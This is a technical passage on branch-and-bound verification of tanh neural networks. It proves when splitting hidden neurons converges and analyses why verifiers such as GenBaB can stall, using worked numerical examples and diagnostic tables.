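- Each zⱼ equals its weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, or of the inputs in the first layer, plus a constant.
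- Each zⱼ lies in [lⱼ, uⱼ].
- Each aⱼ lies between the lower and upper lines for tanh on [lⱼ, uⱼ].

The program is linear because f is a weighted sum of neuron outputs. Every input in the node gives a feasible solution with aⱼ = tanh zⱼ, so β(M) is a valid lower bound. Wang and colleagues use the same program for ReLU, except that they put a triangle around each unsplit neuron's curve instead of a band.

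In the running example, f(x) = tanh(tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1)) on [−1, 1], the root has the intervals [0, 2] for p, [−2, 0] for q and, from interval arithmetic, [0, 1.928] for v. The program's minimum is 0.479. One solution has x = −1 and the following values.

| Neuron | Pre-activation | Output in the program | True output | Relaxation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| q | −2 | −0.964 | −0.964 | 0 |
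| v | 0.964 | 0.479 | 0.746 | 0.267 |

After a split, the verifier needs to redraw only the split neuron's lines. The other neurons can keep their intervals until they are split. The new lines can be looser than the parent's at some points. On [0, 1], for example, the midpoint tangent allows an output of 0.855 at p = 1, where the parent's tangent allowed 0.762. The verifier therefore uses the parent's bound whenever the child's is lower, as in Horst and Tuy's general algorithm.

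### The convergence proof

Suppose that each neuron's interval shrinks to a single point z̄ⱼ along every nested sequence of nodes M₁ ⊇ M₂ ⊇ …. Always halving the widest interval ensures this. Suppose also that the linear program has a solution (xᵏ, zᵏ, aᵏ) on every node Mₖ of the sequence.

Each zⱼᵏ lies in its interval, so it converges to z̄ⱼ. As shown earlier, the lines differ from the tanh curve by at most the width of the interval, so aⱼᵏ − tanh zⱼᵏ tends to zero and aⱼᵏ converges to tanh z̄ⱼ. The inputs xᵏ may not converge, but they all lie in the closed, bounded input box, so some subsequence converges to an input x̄ in the box.

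The network's linear equations hold for every k, so they also hold in the limit. There, every pre-activation is the correct weighted sum and every output is the tanh of its pre-activation, so these are the values the network computes on x̄. Since f is a weighted sum of the outputs, β(Mₖ) converges to f(x̄), which is at least the true minimum μ.

The same argument gives the upper bounds. The verifier runs the network on xᵏ, which is a permitted input even if its true pre-activations fall outside the node. Every convergent subsequence of the xᵏ has a limit whose pre-activations are the z̄ⱼ, so f has the same value at all these limits, and f(xᵏ) − β(Mₖ) tends to zero.

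The earlier results on when a verifier must stop therefore apply here. If μ is above the threshold c, the tree is finite. If μ is below c and the node selection is bound-improving, the verifier eventually finds a counterexample.

Proving f > 0.6 in the running example takes five splits when the verifier always halves the widest interval. It splits p, then q in both children. Two of the four resulting nodes contain only the input x = 0 and have a lower bound of 0.757, so the verifier prunes them. The other two still have a lower bound of 0.479, and splitting v at 0.964 in each raises it to 0.746.

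### Unreachable nodes

The proof also applies to nodes that no input reaches. If the linear program stays feasible along an infinite nested sequence of nodes, the limit x̄ has pre-activations z̄ⱼ that lie in every node of the sequence, so every node is reachable. Below an unreachable node, the program therefore becomes infeasible after finitely many splits on every path. Since each node has only two children, the subtree is finite. This satisfies the condition that deletion by infeasibility is certain in the limit.

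Consider the node with p ≤ 0.5 and v ≥ 1.4 in the running example. The constraint on p means x ≤ −0.5, where v is at most 1.367, so the node is unreachable. But with q still in [−2, 0], the program allows v to reach 1.452 and does not detect this. Splitting q at −1 settles it. The child with q ≥ −1 requires x ≥ 0, which contradicts x ≤ −0.5. In the other child, the new lines for q limit v to 1.385. Both programs are infeasible. (The lower bound on f would also prune this particular node, because f is large when v is.)

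Infeasible nodes take more splits to discard when they are close to feasible. Kannan and Barton measure how far a node is from satisfying the constraints, and prove that a relaxation underestimates this distance by at most a constant times a power of the node's width. In one of their examples, an interval is centred at distance δ from the feasible region. If the relaxation's error equals the width, the algorithm can discard the interval once its half-width is δ/3. If the error is the square root of the width, the half-width must be of order δ², so the algorithm may create many tiny nodes near the boundary. For tanh, the error shrinks with the square of the width, which is faster than in either case.

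### Why the inputs can stay whole

Fixing all the pre-activations usually leaves more than one possible input. Suppose the running example has two inputs, x and y, both in [−1, 1], and uses their average wherever it used x before. As the interval for p shrinks to 1, the set of inputs in the node shrinks to the diagonal from (−1, 1) to (1, −1), which is about 2.83 long. The average is 0 everywhere on this diagonal, so f is 0.909 there.

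The boxes also shrank to a segment in the earlier stall, where the verifier halved only an input that f ignored, but f varied along that segment. Here, all remaining inputs have the same first-layer pre-activations, so they have the same outputs at every layer and the same value of f. The lower bound converges to this value, so the inputs need no further splitting.

Fixing the first-layer pre-activations can still leave a very large set of inputs. For a colour image with 3,072 input values and a first layer of 100 neurons, it imposes 100 linear equations on the input, and the solutions generally form a 2,972-dimensional set. Moving within this set causes no error in the linear program, because the inputs enter it only through exact linear equations.

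### What the published theorems cover

The theorem of Epperly and Pistikopoulos, described earlier, allows an algorithm to split only some variables, y, and leave the others, x, whole. A network fits their conditions if x stands for the inputs and y for all the pre-activations. The inputs appear only in the first layer's equations, where they are linear. Every nonlinear term is the tanh of a single pre-activation, and the bands around tanh become exact as the pre-activation's interval shrinks. The theorem therefore implies that the lower bounds converge to μ if the splitting of the pre-activations is exhaustive and the selection is bound-improving. Nobody seems to have pointed out in print that hidden-neuron splitting is a case of this theorem.

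Kannan and Barton give a general form of the step about relaxation gaps. If a function's slope is bounded, its minimum and maximum on an interval are constant bounds whose error is at most proportional to the interval's width. The tightest convex and concave relaxations are at least as good, so the same limit applies to them. Their example with −xy, where not splitting x slowed convergence, does not carry over to networks, because no input multiplies a pre-activation. For smooth problems whose functions separate x from y in this way, they show that the error can shrink with the square of the width at points that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a constrained minimum.

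Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues use the same kind of result for clustering. Their algorithm splits only the positions of the cluster centres, not the variables that assign data points to clusters. They prove that the upper and lower bounds converge to the minimum if the subdivision of these positions is exhaustive.

### Splitting the neuron with the largest gap

Exhaustive splitting also splits neurons that the program already represents accurately. The largest-gap rule avoids this and still converges. Falk and Soland's proof does not apply directly, because the error at one neuron passes through later layers, but adding an explicit error bound completes the proof.

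Let eⱼ be the relaxation gap of neuron j at the program's solution, and run the network on the program's input x. In the first layer, the true pre-activations equal the program's, so each output differs from the true one by exactly eⱼ. In later layers, a pre-activation inherits the errors of the previous layer's outputs, multiplied by the absolute values of the weights. Since the slope of tanh is at most 1, the output error is at most this inherited error plus the neuron's own gap. Repeating this up to the output gives

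f(x) − β(M) ≤ C₁e₁ + C₂e₂ + … + C_N e_N,

where N is the number of hidden neurons. To find Cⱼ, multiply the absolute weights along each path from neuron j to the output, and add the products over all paths. In the running example every Cⱼ is 1. At the root solution in the table above, the left side is 0.746 − 0.479 and the right side is 0.267, so the two are equal.

Suppose the verifier always splits the neuron with the largest gap, and every cut leaves at least a fixed fraction of the interval on each side. Then along any infinite nested sequence, some neuron's interval shrinks to a point. At the steps that split this neuron, its gap is the largest, so all the gaps tend to zero, as in Falk and Soland's proof. By the inequality, f(x) − β(M) tends to zero too. Since f(x) is at least μ, the lower bound eventually exceeds any threshold below μ, even if the verifier never splits some neurons.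 Unreachable nodes also disappear, because a limit with no gaps is again a true run of the network inside every node of the sequence.

In the running example, the solution at x = −1 has a gap only at v. Splitting v's interval at its midpoint, 0.964, raises the lower bound to 0.746 in both children. The proof of f > 0.6 therefore needs one split instead of five, and p, q and x keep their full ranges.

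Falk and Soland cut each interval at the program's solution instead of leaving a fixed fraction on each side. That works for their chords, which meet the curve at both endpoints, but not for a single midpoint tangent. For tanh on [0, 2], the tangent allows an output of 0.342 at p = 0, where the true output is 0. Cutting at 0 would leave the interval unchanged. If the program also includes the endpoint tangents wherever they are valid bounds, the upper and lower bounds meet at both endpoints and Falk and Soland's argument applies again.

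The inequality also limits the size of the tree. The gap for an interval of width w is at most 0.39w², so in the running example, widths of 0.25 keep the total error below 0.074, within the margin of 0.146. Halving each neuron's interval three times is enough, so always halving the widest interval needs at most 511 splits. But for a network with four layers of 100 neurons, halving every interval once could produce 2^400 nodes.

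### Splitting only the first layer

The verifier does not have to split neurons after the first layer if it recomputes their intervals at every node. The earlier argument for input splitting then applies, starting from the first-layer intervals instead of the input intervals. If the first-layer intervals have width at most w, the interval for f has width at most L′w, where L′ depends only on the weights after the first layer.

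The verifier still has to detect unreachable nodes, because interval arithmetic treats the first-layer neurons as independent. This is easier than in the general case because first-layer pre-activations are linear in the input, so a linear program can determine exactly whether any permitted input satisfies the node's constraints. If such an input exists, the linear program returns one, and running the network on that input gives an upper bound for the node.

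Splitting p at 1 and q at −1 in the running example produces four nodes.

| p | q | Inputs in the node | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | [−2, −1] | [−1, 0] | 0.642 |
| [1, 2] | [−1, 0] | [0, 1] | 0.642 |
| [1, 2] | [−2, −1] | 0 only | 0.909 |
| [0, 1] | [−1, 0] | 0 only | 0 |

Only the last node remains open for the property f > 0.6. Interval arithmetic allows p = 0 and q = 0 there, although the node's only input, x = 0, gives p = 1 and q = −1. Two more splits finish the proof. Splitting p at 0.5 produces one child that contains no inputs, and splitting q at −0.5 in the other child produces a second. The remaining node has p in [0.5, 1] and q in [−1, −0.5], and its lower bound on f is 0.728, which is above 0.6.

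Some first-layer neurons need not be split either. In this example q = p − 2, so narrowing p narrows q, provided the verifier recomputes q's interval with the linear program. In general, it is enough to split a set of first-layer neurons whose weight vectors span those of all the others. This set never has to contain more neurons than the network has inputs, and it may contain far fewer. For the CIFAR-10 networks with four layers of 100 neurons, it contains at most 100 neurons, compared with 3,072 inputs and 400 hidden neurons.

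### Multipliers in place of the linear program

Solving a linear program at every node takes too long for large networks, so GenBaB uses bound propagation with a multiplier for each split constraint. For ReLU, Wang and colleagues prove that bound propagation reaches the linear program's optimum if the intermediate bounds are fixed and the multipliers and slopes are optimal. A similar result holds for tanh if every neuron has one lower line, one upper line, and a multiplier for each end of its interval.

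By linear-programming duality, the best combination of the constraints gives a bound equal to the program's minimum. For each neuron, bound propagation uses only the lower line or only the upper line, depending on the sign of the neuron's coefficient, whereas the best combination might put extra weight on both. That extra weight adds a positive multiple of the lower line minus the upper line to the bound. This difference is at most zero on the neuron's interval [l, u], so it has the form −s(z − l) − t(u − z) with s and t at least 0. The multipliers for the two ends of the interval can supply exactly these terms.

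For example, the upper line minus the lower line for tanh on [0, 2] is 0.342 − 0.062z, which equals 0.109z + 0.171(2 − z). The extra weight is therefore unnecessary, and optimal multipliers give the same bound as the linear program. If a neuron has several lower lines, the verifier must also be able to mix them. The adjustable slope in Wang and colleagues' method does this for the two lower lines of a ReLU.

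Duality also handles unreachable nodes whose linear program is infeasible. Any choice of multipliers gives a finite bound because the input box is bounded, so duality implies that suitable multipliers can raise the bound without limit, as they do for ReLU. This argument needs no constraint qualification, unlike Dür and Horst's result for general partly convex problems.

With optimal multipliers, the convergence proof for lower bounds therefore carries over unchanged, even if the verifier recomputes only the split neuron's interval, as GenBaB does. The proof for upper bounds does not carry over directly, because bound propagation ends by minimising a linear function over the whole input box, and the minimiser may be far from the input in the linear program's solution. The verifier can still prove a true property with a positive margin. To guarantee that it finds a counterexample to a false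 property, it can occasionally solve the linear program for the node with the smallest lower bound and run the network on the resulting input.

Approximately optimal multipliers are enough. If they always bring the bound to within η of the linear program's minimum, with η less than the margin μ − c, the lower bounds still eventually exceed c. On infeasible nodes, the verifier has to increase the multipliers until the bound passes c.

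But running a fixed number of improvement steps doesn't guarantee such accuracy. Kannan and Barton's convergence result for that case requires the algorithm to split all the variables, so it does not apply when the inputs aren't split.

In the running example, suppose the intervals shrink to p = 1.5, q = −0.5 and v = 1.367, which correspond to x = 0.5 and f = 0.878. With all multipliers at 0, bound propagation extends the lines for these short intervals across the whole input box. In the limit, the resulting linear function has slope −0.139, so its minimum is 0.809, at x = 1, and further splitting cannot raise it. A multiplier of 0.139 on the upper limit for p cancels the slope, and the bound then converges to 0.878.

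## How hidden-neuron splitting can stall

The convergence proofs above require lower bounds that use every split constraint and a rule that keeps splitting any neuron with a large relaxation gap. Practical verifiers compromise on both to save time, so they can stall even on a property that holds with a positive margin.

### Bounds that ignore the split constraints

The network f(x) = tanh x on [−1, 1] has a single neuron, whose pre-activation is x itself. If splitting has narrowed the pre-activation to a short interval around 0.5, the lower line is close to the tangent at 0.5, which is 0.462 + 0.786(x − 0.5). On that interval f is about 0.46, but a verifier that ignores the split constraint minimises the line over the whole input box and gets a lower bound of about −0.72, at x = −1. Further splitting around 0.5 only brings the line closer to the tangent, so the bound stays near −0.72.

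This can prevent the verifier from proving a true property. The minimum of f is −0.762, so tanh x > −0.8 holds, but the bound at the root is −0.871. The verifier can prune [0, 1] after a split at 0, and [−1, −0.5] after a split at −0.5. On any interval inside [−0.5, 0], however, the lower line is a tangent that touches the curve between −0.5 and 0. Every such tangent is at or below −0.855 at x = −1, so the verifier never prunes any descendant of [−0.5, 0], although f is at least −0.462 on that interval.

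The condition that fails is strong consistency, because the bounds do not converge to the value of f at the limit point. Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two inputs, x and y, in [−1, 1]. Ordinary bound propagation gives x + y the range [−2, 2] and cannot use a split constraint such as x − y ≥ 0. (That constraint happens to leave the range of x + y unchanged, but it narrows the range of x − 2y from [−3, 3] to [−1, 3].)

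GenBaB avoids this failure by adding a multiplier for each split constraint. On [−0.5, 0], the linear lower bound is −0.245 + 0.940(x + 0.25). Adding 0.940(−0.5 − x) cancels the slope and gives a lower bound of −0.480, so the verifier can prune the node immediately.

### Multipliers that stay too small

The multipliers help only if they become large enough. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the Adam optimiser ran for 20 iterations per node. The step size for the multipliers started at 0.05 and shrank by 2% per iteration. Adam moves a parameter by about the step size per iteration as long as the gradient stays the same, so a multiplier that starts at 0 can reach only about 0.83 in 20 iterations.

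Multiplying the previous example by 10 gives f(x) = 10 tanh x and the property f > −8, with a margin of 0.38. If the multipliers are at most 0.83, the lower bound on every interval inside [−0.5, 0] is below −8.1, so the search stalls again. To verify the property on the short intervals, the multiplier would have to reach about 2.1, which takes about 95 iterations. If the factor is 20 and the threshold −16, the multiplier would have to reach about 4.2, which no number of iterations can achieve because the shrinking steps add up to at most 2.5.

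GenBaB uses the same kind of multipliers, so it can fail the same way if it starts them from zero at each node and runs a similar schedule. Starting each child from its parent's multipliers removes the limit, since they can then keep growing along a path. Dividing f and the threshold by 10 also avoids the failure in this example, because the required multipliers shrink by the same factor.

Solving the linear program exactly is the most reliable repair, but it takes much longer. On one CIFAR-10 network, Wang and colleagues compared their verifier with an older one that used the same splitting rule but solved a linear program at each node. The older verifier averaged about 1,020 branches in 2,368 seconds, and theirs averaged 510,000 in 226 seconds. The older one therefore took about 2.3 seconds per branch, compared with 0.0004 for theirs, although part of the difference comes from running theirs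 on a graphics processor. Solving the linear program at, say, every twentieth level of the tree is enough to guarantee convergence, because every infinite path passes through infinitely many of those levels.

Since f is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, the verifier can also bound it with much less computation by applying interval arithmetic to the current intervals of those neurons alone. In the example with the factor 10, this gives −4.62 on [−0.5, 0], so the verifier can prune the node without any multipliers. If the verifier keeps splitting every neuron in the last hidden layer, these bounds converge to the correct value on any nested sequence that shrinks to a true run of the network, but they fail on sequences of unreachable nodes.

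### Unreachable nodes

In the running example, f(x) = tanh(tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1)) on [−1, 1], let p = x + 1 and q = x − 1, and consider the node with p in [0, h] and q in [−h, 0]. When h is below 1, no input satisfies both split constraints, because p ≤ h requires x ≤ h − 1 and q ≥ −h requires x ≥ 1 − h. Interval arithmetic does not detect this conflict and returns a lower bound of 0 for every h, so the verifier can keep splitting this node forever without proving f > 0.6.

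Here deletion by infeasibility is not certain in the limit. Nodes that contain no input become common as the intervals shrink. If the verifier halves the intervals for p and q three times each, it produces 64 combinations. Of these, 42 contain no input, 14 contain a single input, and 8 contain more than one.

The linear program includes both constraints, so it rejects the node whenever h is below 1. Multipliers can also reject it, because with a multiplier β on each constraint, the added terms sum to β(2 − 2h), which grows without limit as β increases. In general, if the regions that two constraints allow for x are a distance δ apart, equal multipliers β add βδ to the bound. With β limited to 0.83 and δ = 0.1, they add only 0.083, which may not be enough to prune the node.

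Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimiser can miss infeasible nodes for this reason. For ReLU, they guarantee completeness by using a line search once the verifier has split every neuron whose interval straddles zero. A tanh search never reaches a final stage like this, so GenBaB would need to run the more careful optimisation at regular levels of the search tree.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes ReLU verifiers that test feasibility by propagating bounds at every node. For the node above, propagating intervals only forwards from the input box would not expose the contradiction, because the box still allows p in [0, 2] and q in [−2, 0]. The verifier also has to propagate the split constraints backwards to the input, as in the opening example.

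### Frozen intermediate bounds

GenBaB recomputes the interval of the neuron it splits but not those of other neurons. Suppose v keeps the interval [0, 1.928] from interval arithmetic, and the verifier splits only p and q. As x approaches −1, f approaches 0.746, but the lower line for the last neuron gives only 0.479, the same as at the root. This line stays at or below 0.6 for every input more than about 0.725 from zero, so the verifier never proves f > 0.6.

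Even exact linear programming doesn't help, because the error comes from the line for v. The bounds are not strongly consistent if the verifier splits only p and q. If it also splits v, the single cut described earlier completes the proof, even with the interval frozen. GenBaB can therefore stall in this way only if its selection rule doesn't select v. In this example it would select v, because splitting v raises its estimate from 0.479 to 0.746, while splitting p or q doesn't raise it.

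Belotti, Lee and colleagues (2008) similarly write in *Branching and Bounds Tightening Techniques for Non-Convex MINLP* that tightening variables' bounds is not essential for convergence but can make the search much faster. They discuss Couenne, a general-purpose solver that gives each operation in a formula its own variable. Couenne also solves a linear program at each node. If the solution violates a nonlinear constraint, Couenne adds a linear constraint that excludes the solution, where possible, and solves the program again.

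Recomputing the later intervals after each split removes the problem without splitting v. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* describes recomputing them as a way to limit the tree's growth. Wang and colleagues' program can also do this, but they found it too slow to do at every node. Recomputing at regular levels of the tree is enough for convergence, as with the multipliers.

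Akinwande and colleagues recompute later bounds in a related setting, where a network repeatedly controls a physical system such as an aircraft. When their verifier splits the set of possible states at an intermediate time, it recalculates the possible later states separately for each piece. They compared this with splitting only the initial set, allowing 96 children in both cases. On two benchmarks, splitting at intermediate times reduced the volume of the final set by a factor of 1.4 and 1.7, but took 25% and 15% longer.

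Another option is to compute tighter intervals once, before the search. For some small networks, Wang and colleagues spent up to 80% of the time limit doing this with mixed-integer programming. In the running example, the exact range of v is [0.964, 1.523], and using it reduces the largest error of the lower line from 0.269 to 0.019. The search can still stall if the margin is smaller than 0.019.

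### Neurons that the rule never selects

A rule that always chooses the split with the largest immediate improvement can neglect a neuron forever. Take

f(x, y) = tanh x + tanh(−x) + 0.1 tanh y, with x and y in [−1, 1],

and the property f > −0.1. The first two terms cancel, so the minimum is −0.076 and the property holds. The network has three hidden neurons, with pre-activations x, −x and y. On [−1, 1], the lower line for each is −0.055 + 0.816z, so the relaxation allows tanh x + tanh(−x) to be −0.109 at every x.

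Splitting the first neuron at x = 0 improves neither child. The neuron's lower line touches the curve at x = −0.458 and x = 1, so each half contains a point where no valid lower bound on tanh x can be higher. The relaxation therefore still allows −0.109 in both halves. The same is true if the verifier splits the second neuron instead. Splitting y at 0 raises the bound from −0.196 to −0.195 in one child and −0.109 in the other. With midpoint tangents, splitting y keeps raising the bound in both children as y approaches −1, so the rule always chooses y. The bounds on this path converge to −0.185, and the verifier never proves the property.

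This happens even though the rule uses the exact bounds of the children. GenBaB uses estimates, so it may choose differently on this network, but its estimates can also be misleading because they minimise over the whole input box. For f(x) = tanh x and the node [−0.5, 0], the estimate is −0.950 before a split at −0.25. The estimates for the two children are −0.903 and −0.986, so the split appears to worsen the bound for one child. With the split constraints included, the bound rises from −0.480 to −0.467 in one child and −0.247 in the other.

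Akinwande and colleagues score each neuron by the size of the bound's gradient with respect to it. If this gradient is the coefficient from bound propagation, it does not shrink to zero with the neuron's interval. For f(x, y) = tanh x + 0.4 tanh y, the coefficient of x falls to 0.42 as x's interval shrinks toward −1, while the coefficient of y stays at 0.33 until the verifier splits y. Along this path, the rule would keep splitting x and never split y, so the lower bounds would converge to −1.110 instead of the minimum, −1.066. Multiplying the coefficient by the largest possible relaxation gap on the neuron's current interval would fix this.

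ReLU verifiers often have some protection against neglecting neurons. When the improvement scores are very small, they use a backup score based on the height at which the neuron's upper line crosses the vertical axis. For a ReLU, this height is also the largest gap between the line and the curve, so the backup score is a form of largest-gap rule. When Shi and colleagues tested it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a ReLU network, GenBaB verified 46.0% with its own score alone, 45.0% with the backup score alone, and 46.2% with both. Shi and colleagues left the design of a backup score for other activation functions to future work, so GenBaB has no such protection on tanh networks.

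One fix is to make the verifier split the widest interval at every tenth level of the tree. This guarantees that every neuron's interval shrinks, but with 400 neurons it may take 4,000 levels to halve them all. Wang and colleagues' verifier averaged about 208,000 branches per property on one benchmark with its better splitting rule. A balanced binary tree with that many nodes is about 18 levels deep, so each path would contain one or two forced splits.

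The largest-gap rule uses those few splits better, because it chooses the neuron responsible for the most error. This is closer to the aim in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026), which describes choosing a neuron as a way to minimise the global relaxation error. In the example with three neurons, the gap for y falls below the gaps for the other two after at most two splits, and the rule then selects one of them.

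The verifier can also apply the largest-gap rule at every tenth level and its usual score elsewhere. The earlier convergence proof for the largest-gap rule still applies, because every infinite path passes through infinitely many of those levels. If the verifier has no linear-programming solution from which to compute the gaps, it can use the largest possible gap on each neuron's interval instead.

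### Cuts that drift towards an endpoint

As shown earlier, splitting a neuron infinitely often does not help if the cuts remove smaller and smaller pieces. GenBaB does not enforce a minimum split fraction. It takes cutting points from a table and uses the midpoint only when the table gives no valid point.

It still avoids this failure if a valid point must lie strictly inside the interval. The table contains finitely many cutting points. Once the verifier cuts a neuron's interval at one of them, that point is an endpoint or lies outside the interval, so no later cut on the same path can use it. After finitely many cuts, every further cut is at a midpoint and halves the interval.

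Some of the cuts before that may be wasteful. Since the table stops at 5, the entry closest to the interval [4, 30] is [4, 5], and the cut falls near 4.4. On the larger child, the next cuts move towards 5 in smaller and smaller steps, until the table has no point left and the verifier cuts near 17.5. The effect on the bounds is small, because tanh is almost flat beyond 4.

VeriNet's rule also avoids stalling, because every cut halves the neuron's output interval. Repeated cuts shrink that interval to a point, and since tanh is strictly increasing, the pre-activation interval shrinks to a point too. Wu and colleagues' method, which puts a bend in the bound at a false counterexample, doesn't guarantee this, because the counterexamples can approach an endpoint of the interval. It would if each cut were kept at least a tenth of the interval's width from both endpoints.

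### Rounding error

In single precision, which is common on graphics processors, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart. After 23 halvings of [1, 2], no single-precision number lies between the endpoints, and a program that doesn't check for this could create a child identical to its parent.

The bounds stop improving well before that. On an interval of width 0.001, the gap between the tanh curve and its bounding lines is at most 4 × 10⁻⁷, which is comparable to the rounding error from a few operations. Shorter intervals can even make the bound worse, because the verifier computes a chord's slope by dividing the difference between two nearly equal outputs by the interval's width. At a width of 10⁻⁵, rounding outputs near 0.9 can change the slope by about 0.006. If the verifier then extends the line across an input box of width 2, the error in the bound can reach about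 0.012.

A verifier that rounds every bound outwards stays sound, but its bounds converge only to within some error ρ of the true value, so it can stall on a property whose margin is smaller than ρ. Without outward rounding, it may prune a node that contains a counterexample. Shi and colleagues do not bound the rounding error in GenBaB, so its users cannot tell which margins are too small. Double precision reduces ρ by a factor of several hundred million. The adjustable lines of Kern and colleagues also help, because the verifier sets their slope directly instead of dividing by the width.

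### Telling a stall from a slow search

A full binary tree with 30 levels has about a billion leaves, but following a single path for 1,000 levels requires bounding only 2,000 nodes. At a tenth of a second per node, this takes less than four minutes. To follow such a path, the verifier can start from its deepest open node and always continue with the child that has the smaller lower bound.

At each level, the verifier should record each neuron's largest possible relaxation gap, multiplied by the constant Cⱼ from the earlier error bound. If the bounds come from the linear program or from optimal multipliers, the lower bound is at most the sum of these products below f at the program's input. Once the sum is smaller than the margin, the verifier can always prune the node.

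The table shows these measurements for the stall with frozen bounds, on the path towards x = −1. All the constants are 1, and the margin is 0.146.

| Splits of p and q | Largest gap at p | Largest gap at q | Largest gap at v | Sum | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.342 | 0.342 | 0.319 | 1.00 | 0.479 |
| 1 each | 0.094 | 0.053 | 0.319 | 0.47 | 0.479 |
| 2 each | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.319 | 0.34 | 0.479 |
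| 3 each | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.319 | 0.32 | 0.479 |

The lower bound never changes, even though the gaps show that the splits are removing the error at p and q. The error at v remains, and it is larger than the margin. Splitting v at 0.964 after the last row would reduce the sum to about 0.09 in the lower child, so the verifier would have to prune that child.

In a slow search, the sum keeps falling, but a path may be 1,200 levels long if the network has 400 neurons and each interval needs three halvings. With a rule that always splits the widest interval, the gap at one neuron can stay the same for hundreds of levels before the rule splits that neuron's interval. An unchanged gap is therefore evidence of a stall only if it lasts longer than the rule should take to return to that neuron. A rule based on improvement scores has no such limit, so the verifier should also test what happens when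 it changes the calculation at the deepest node.

| Change at the deepest node | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the linear program with the same intervals | The bound rises | Ignored split constraints or multipliers that are too small |
| Solve the linear program with the same intervals | The program is infeasible | An unreachable node that the usual bound does not detect |
| Recompute the intervals of all later neurons | The bound rises | Frozen intermediate bounds |
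| Split the neuron with the largest weighted gap | The bound rises in both children | A neglected neuron |
| Compare the last few cuts of one neuron | Each removes a smaller share of the interval | Cuts that drift towards an endpoint |
| Repeat the calculation in double precision | The bound rises | Rounding error |

In the last row of the frozen-bounds example, solving the linear program leaves the bound at 0.479. Recomputing the interval for v raises the bound to 0.744, and splitting v raises it to 0.746, so either step would end the stall.

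These tests can miss a stall that ends only when two neurons are both split, such as the one with tanh x and tanh(−x), where splitting either neuron alone does not raise the bound. The verifier should therefore also run the network on the input from the linear program's solution and compare the output with the lower bound. If the two are far apart, the relaxation is still loose, and the verifier should continue with the largest-gap rule for several levels. If they are close and the node is still open, the output is near or below the threshold. The verifier has then found either a counterexample or an input with a small margin, and a small margin makes the search slow even when every bound converges.
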